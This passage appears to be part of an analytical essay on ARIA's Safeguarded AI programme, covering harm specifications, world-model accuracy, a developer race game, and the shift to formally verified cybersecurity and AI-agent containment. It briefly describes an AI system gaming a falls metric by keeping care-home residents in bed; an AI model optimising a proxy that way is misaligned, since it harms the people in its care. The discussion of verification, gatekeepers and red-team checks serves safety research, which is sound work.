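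Someone could still define "Harmed" as a boundary violation, but they would first need a version of infiltration that gives a yes-or-no answer for a single trajectory, since Critch's measure averages over many. Defining harm separately for each application is easier, but it gives up one of the main attractions of boundaries, that a single rule might catch harms nobody had thought to list.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider family of approaches that includes the programme. Each approach uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which provides a proof or a numerical bound. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, later took over the programme. The paper doesn't use agent boundaries or cite Critch.

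The paper ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 is handwritten rules for limited properties, and level 6 is handwritten rules that cover safety comprehensively. A working definition of boundary violations would have been an attempt at something like level 6, while definitions for single applications are closer to level 3.

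Part of the reasoning behind boundaries still appears in the paper. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. One example is that an AI system must have no incentive to influence the outside world. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Dalrymple's earlier features had a best possible score of 0 for the same reason.

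They acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases, and that a simpler substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a care home might use recorded falls as a measure of harm. This could work well until an AI system reduced falls by keeping residents in bed all day, which would harm them in other ways.

An appendix gives a more general definition based on causal models. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the modeller chooses a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if the outcome's utility is below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

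The appendix's definition can give a different answer from ARIA's formula. Suppose a patient's outcome would be 0.2 without treatment, 0.5 with drug A and 0.9 with drug B, and that the default is 0.7. An AI system chooses drug A. Under the appendix's definition it has harmed her, because 0.5 is below the default and drug B would have been better. If "Harmed" in ARIA's formula means ending up below 0.7, she counts as harmed whether the system acts or does nothing, so the system is not responsible under that formula. If the default were 0.4, the system would not have caused harm under either rule.

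The appendix's definition is better at detecting poor help, but the result depends on a default that somebody has to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and accept that applying it to a complex world model would be challenging. Their example specification for a household robot requires it to carry out chores and navigate safely, "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but does not define harm.

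### Specifications in the funded applications

The programme's first applications were meant to supply such definitions. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase with ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine funded projects.

SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn, concerns the electricity grid. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries could adjust when they use power, but there are too many for a traditional central controller. The team is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions while working with the others. Grid operators haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The announcement promises "rigorous safety specifications" but doesn't state one.

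To apply ARIA's formula to the project, the team could let V be the households on the network and count a household as harmed if it loses power for more than an hour. Doing nothing could mean letting the devices run whenever their owners switch them on. The specification would then limit the chance that the AI system causes a power cut for any household.

That limit would be extremely strict for a large network. With a million households and independent faults, each household's risk would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion. Real faults tend to affect whole streets at once, which would allow a higher risk per household, but engineers would probably still prefer to limit the number of households affected. The definition would also treat a thawed freezer and a stopped ventilator alike. To distinguish them, the model would need to include the people in each home and what they depend on.

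The other Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, checks AI systems that manage business processes. It uses PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in formal models, and compares the systems with safety benchmarks, which the announcement doesn't specify.

A third project, SAILS, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply processes. This work is useful because defining harm requires knowing which failures matter. But ARIA's account gives no specification for this project either, so none of these descriptions shows how well the harm formula works in practice.

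### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A proof about harm is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle, because small differences can grow into large ones.

A model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

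This is correct, but the model has to be very accurate. If the chance of a model error is 1 in 1,000 each day, the guarantee for a year is only 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. To keep the risk from model errors below 1 in 10,000 over a year, the daily chance would have to be below about 1 in 3.7 million. It's hard to see how anyone could show that a model that includes people is this accurate.

Their second reply is that sufficiently accurate models should be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. However, a system can predict well without a model that people can read and check. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

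Third, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to the claim that testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. A precise number may also give people more confidence in the model than is justified.

Human behaviour is especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of a person could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing a range of actions each person might take and requiring the proof to cover all of them, without assigning them probabilities.

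For physical safety, this can work if the range is narrow. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop, and a pedestrian might run in any direction at 3 metres per second. The robot has to stay at least 3 metres plus its braking distance away from the pedestrian. This is feasible in a warehouse but would stop the robot from passing anyone on a narrow pavement. Designers could assume that pedestrians don't suddenly run at robots, but the proof would then not cover those who do.

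Social harm is harder still because, as with mass manipulation, a range wide enough to cover every possible response may exclude every useful policy. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a system may need weaker models of society than of its own machinery. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup controller if it is. That would help when a sensor fails, but less when the first sign of an error is an injury or a panic.

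The 2024 thesis partly avoids the objection by focusing on applications in subjects that scientists already understand, that don't depend too sensitively on starting conditions, and for which good measurements exist. Electricity grids and supply chains meet these criteria more easily than elections or social media. In version 2.0, ARIA suggests that for subjects such as epidemics and the economy, the aim may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to proving that it is consistent. This is more realistic, but a consistent model can still be wrong about who will be harmed.

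### From machine learning to cybersecurity

The original plan relied on specialised AI systems to help build world models and find proofs. ARIA intended to give a single organisation £18 million to develop them, but cancelled the award in November 2025, close to the application deadline. Dalrymple told ARIA that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

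The £18 million went to the programme's tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the initial focus. The existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

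Ammann's version 2.0 gives a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement to use AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The first thesis depended heavily on such agreement. Dalrymple illustrated this with a game between two developers, each choosing between safe designs and mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI and avoiding an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. The expected payoffs to one developer are:

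| Own choice | Other developer chooses safe designs | Other developer chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

In the model, each developer does best by making the same choice as the other. With the numbers used, a developer should choose safe designs only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. Those numbers assume a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe designs, and are illustrative, not a forecast. If developers no longer expect agreement, they have little reason in this model to wait for proofs. Ammann responded by concentrating on making society more resilient, which helps even if nobody else cooperates.

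The programme had practical reasons for choosing cybersecurity. AI systems were already finding serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Dalrymple also expected faster feedback from software than from physical systems. The programme team added that dangerous AI capabilities were becoming openly available, contrary to one of the programme's original hypotheses.

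The modelling problem is also much easier in cybersecurity. ARIA argues in the May 2026 call for proposals that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer have a limited range, which engineers can in principle describe completely. If they specify how a program may behave and prove that it never behaves otherwise, such an attack has nothing to exploit.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A firewall was also one of Critch's original examples of a boundary. The specification for Dalrymple's firewall might be that no message reaches a pump's controller without a valid key. This requires no definition of harm, model of human behaviour or comparison with doing nothing, because the people who write the rules have already decided which crossings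 are violations.

Like Critch's measure, such a specification can miss deception. A message that tricks an employee into handing over a key satisfies the rule, just as a lie reaches a person through the ordinary senses. ARIA excludes this kind of deception from its claim, along with badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost.

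ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete. The call therefore sets up eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. Earlier proposals for boundary specifications lacked this sensible check. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, whose targets included containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

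Much depends on whether AI can reduce the work needed to write proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. In a 2025 benchmark, general-purpose language models produced verified programs for 82% of specifications in one formal language and 27% in another. But the researchers supplied the specifications, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether AI could help define harm.

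The new direction is more likely to produce something useful by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. It also postpones the first thesis's goal of refuting the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. A secure firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't refute that claim for a system that drives vehicles or treats patients. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

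### What survived the change

Research on combining people's preferences survived partly because, before the cancellation, ARIA had moved it from the machine-learning part of the programme to the part that builds tools. In Version 2.0, ARIA still seeks bargaining solutions, and now also seeks methods that work when stakeholders' attitudes to risk are only partly known. These methods matter for harm limits because few people could say whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

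Version 2.0 also keeps counterfactual limits on harm but states them less precisely. It replaces the formula with an example in words, a cap on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could still mean that the system must not harm anyone who would otherwise have been safe, but it could also mean that harmful outcomes must not become more likely overall. The system that reduces harmful scenarios from 20 to 5 fails under the first reading and passes under the second.
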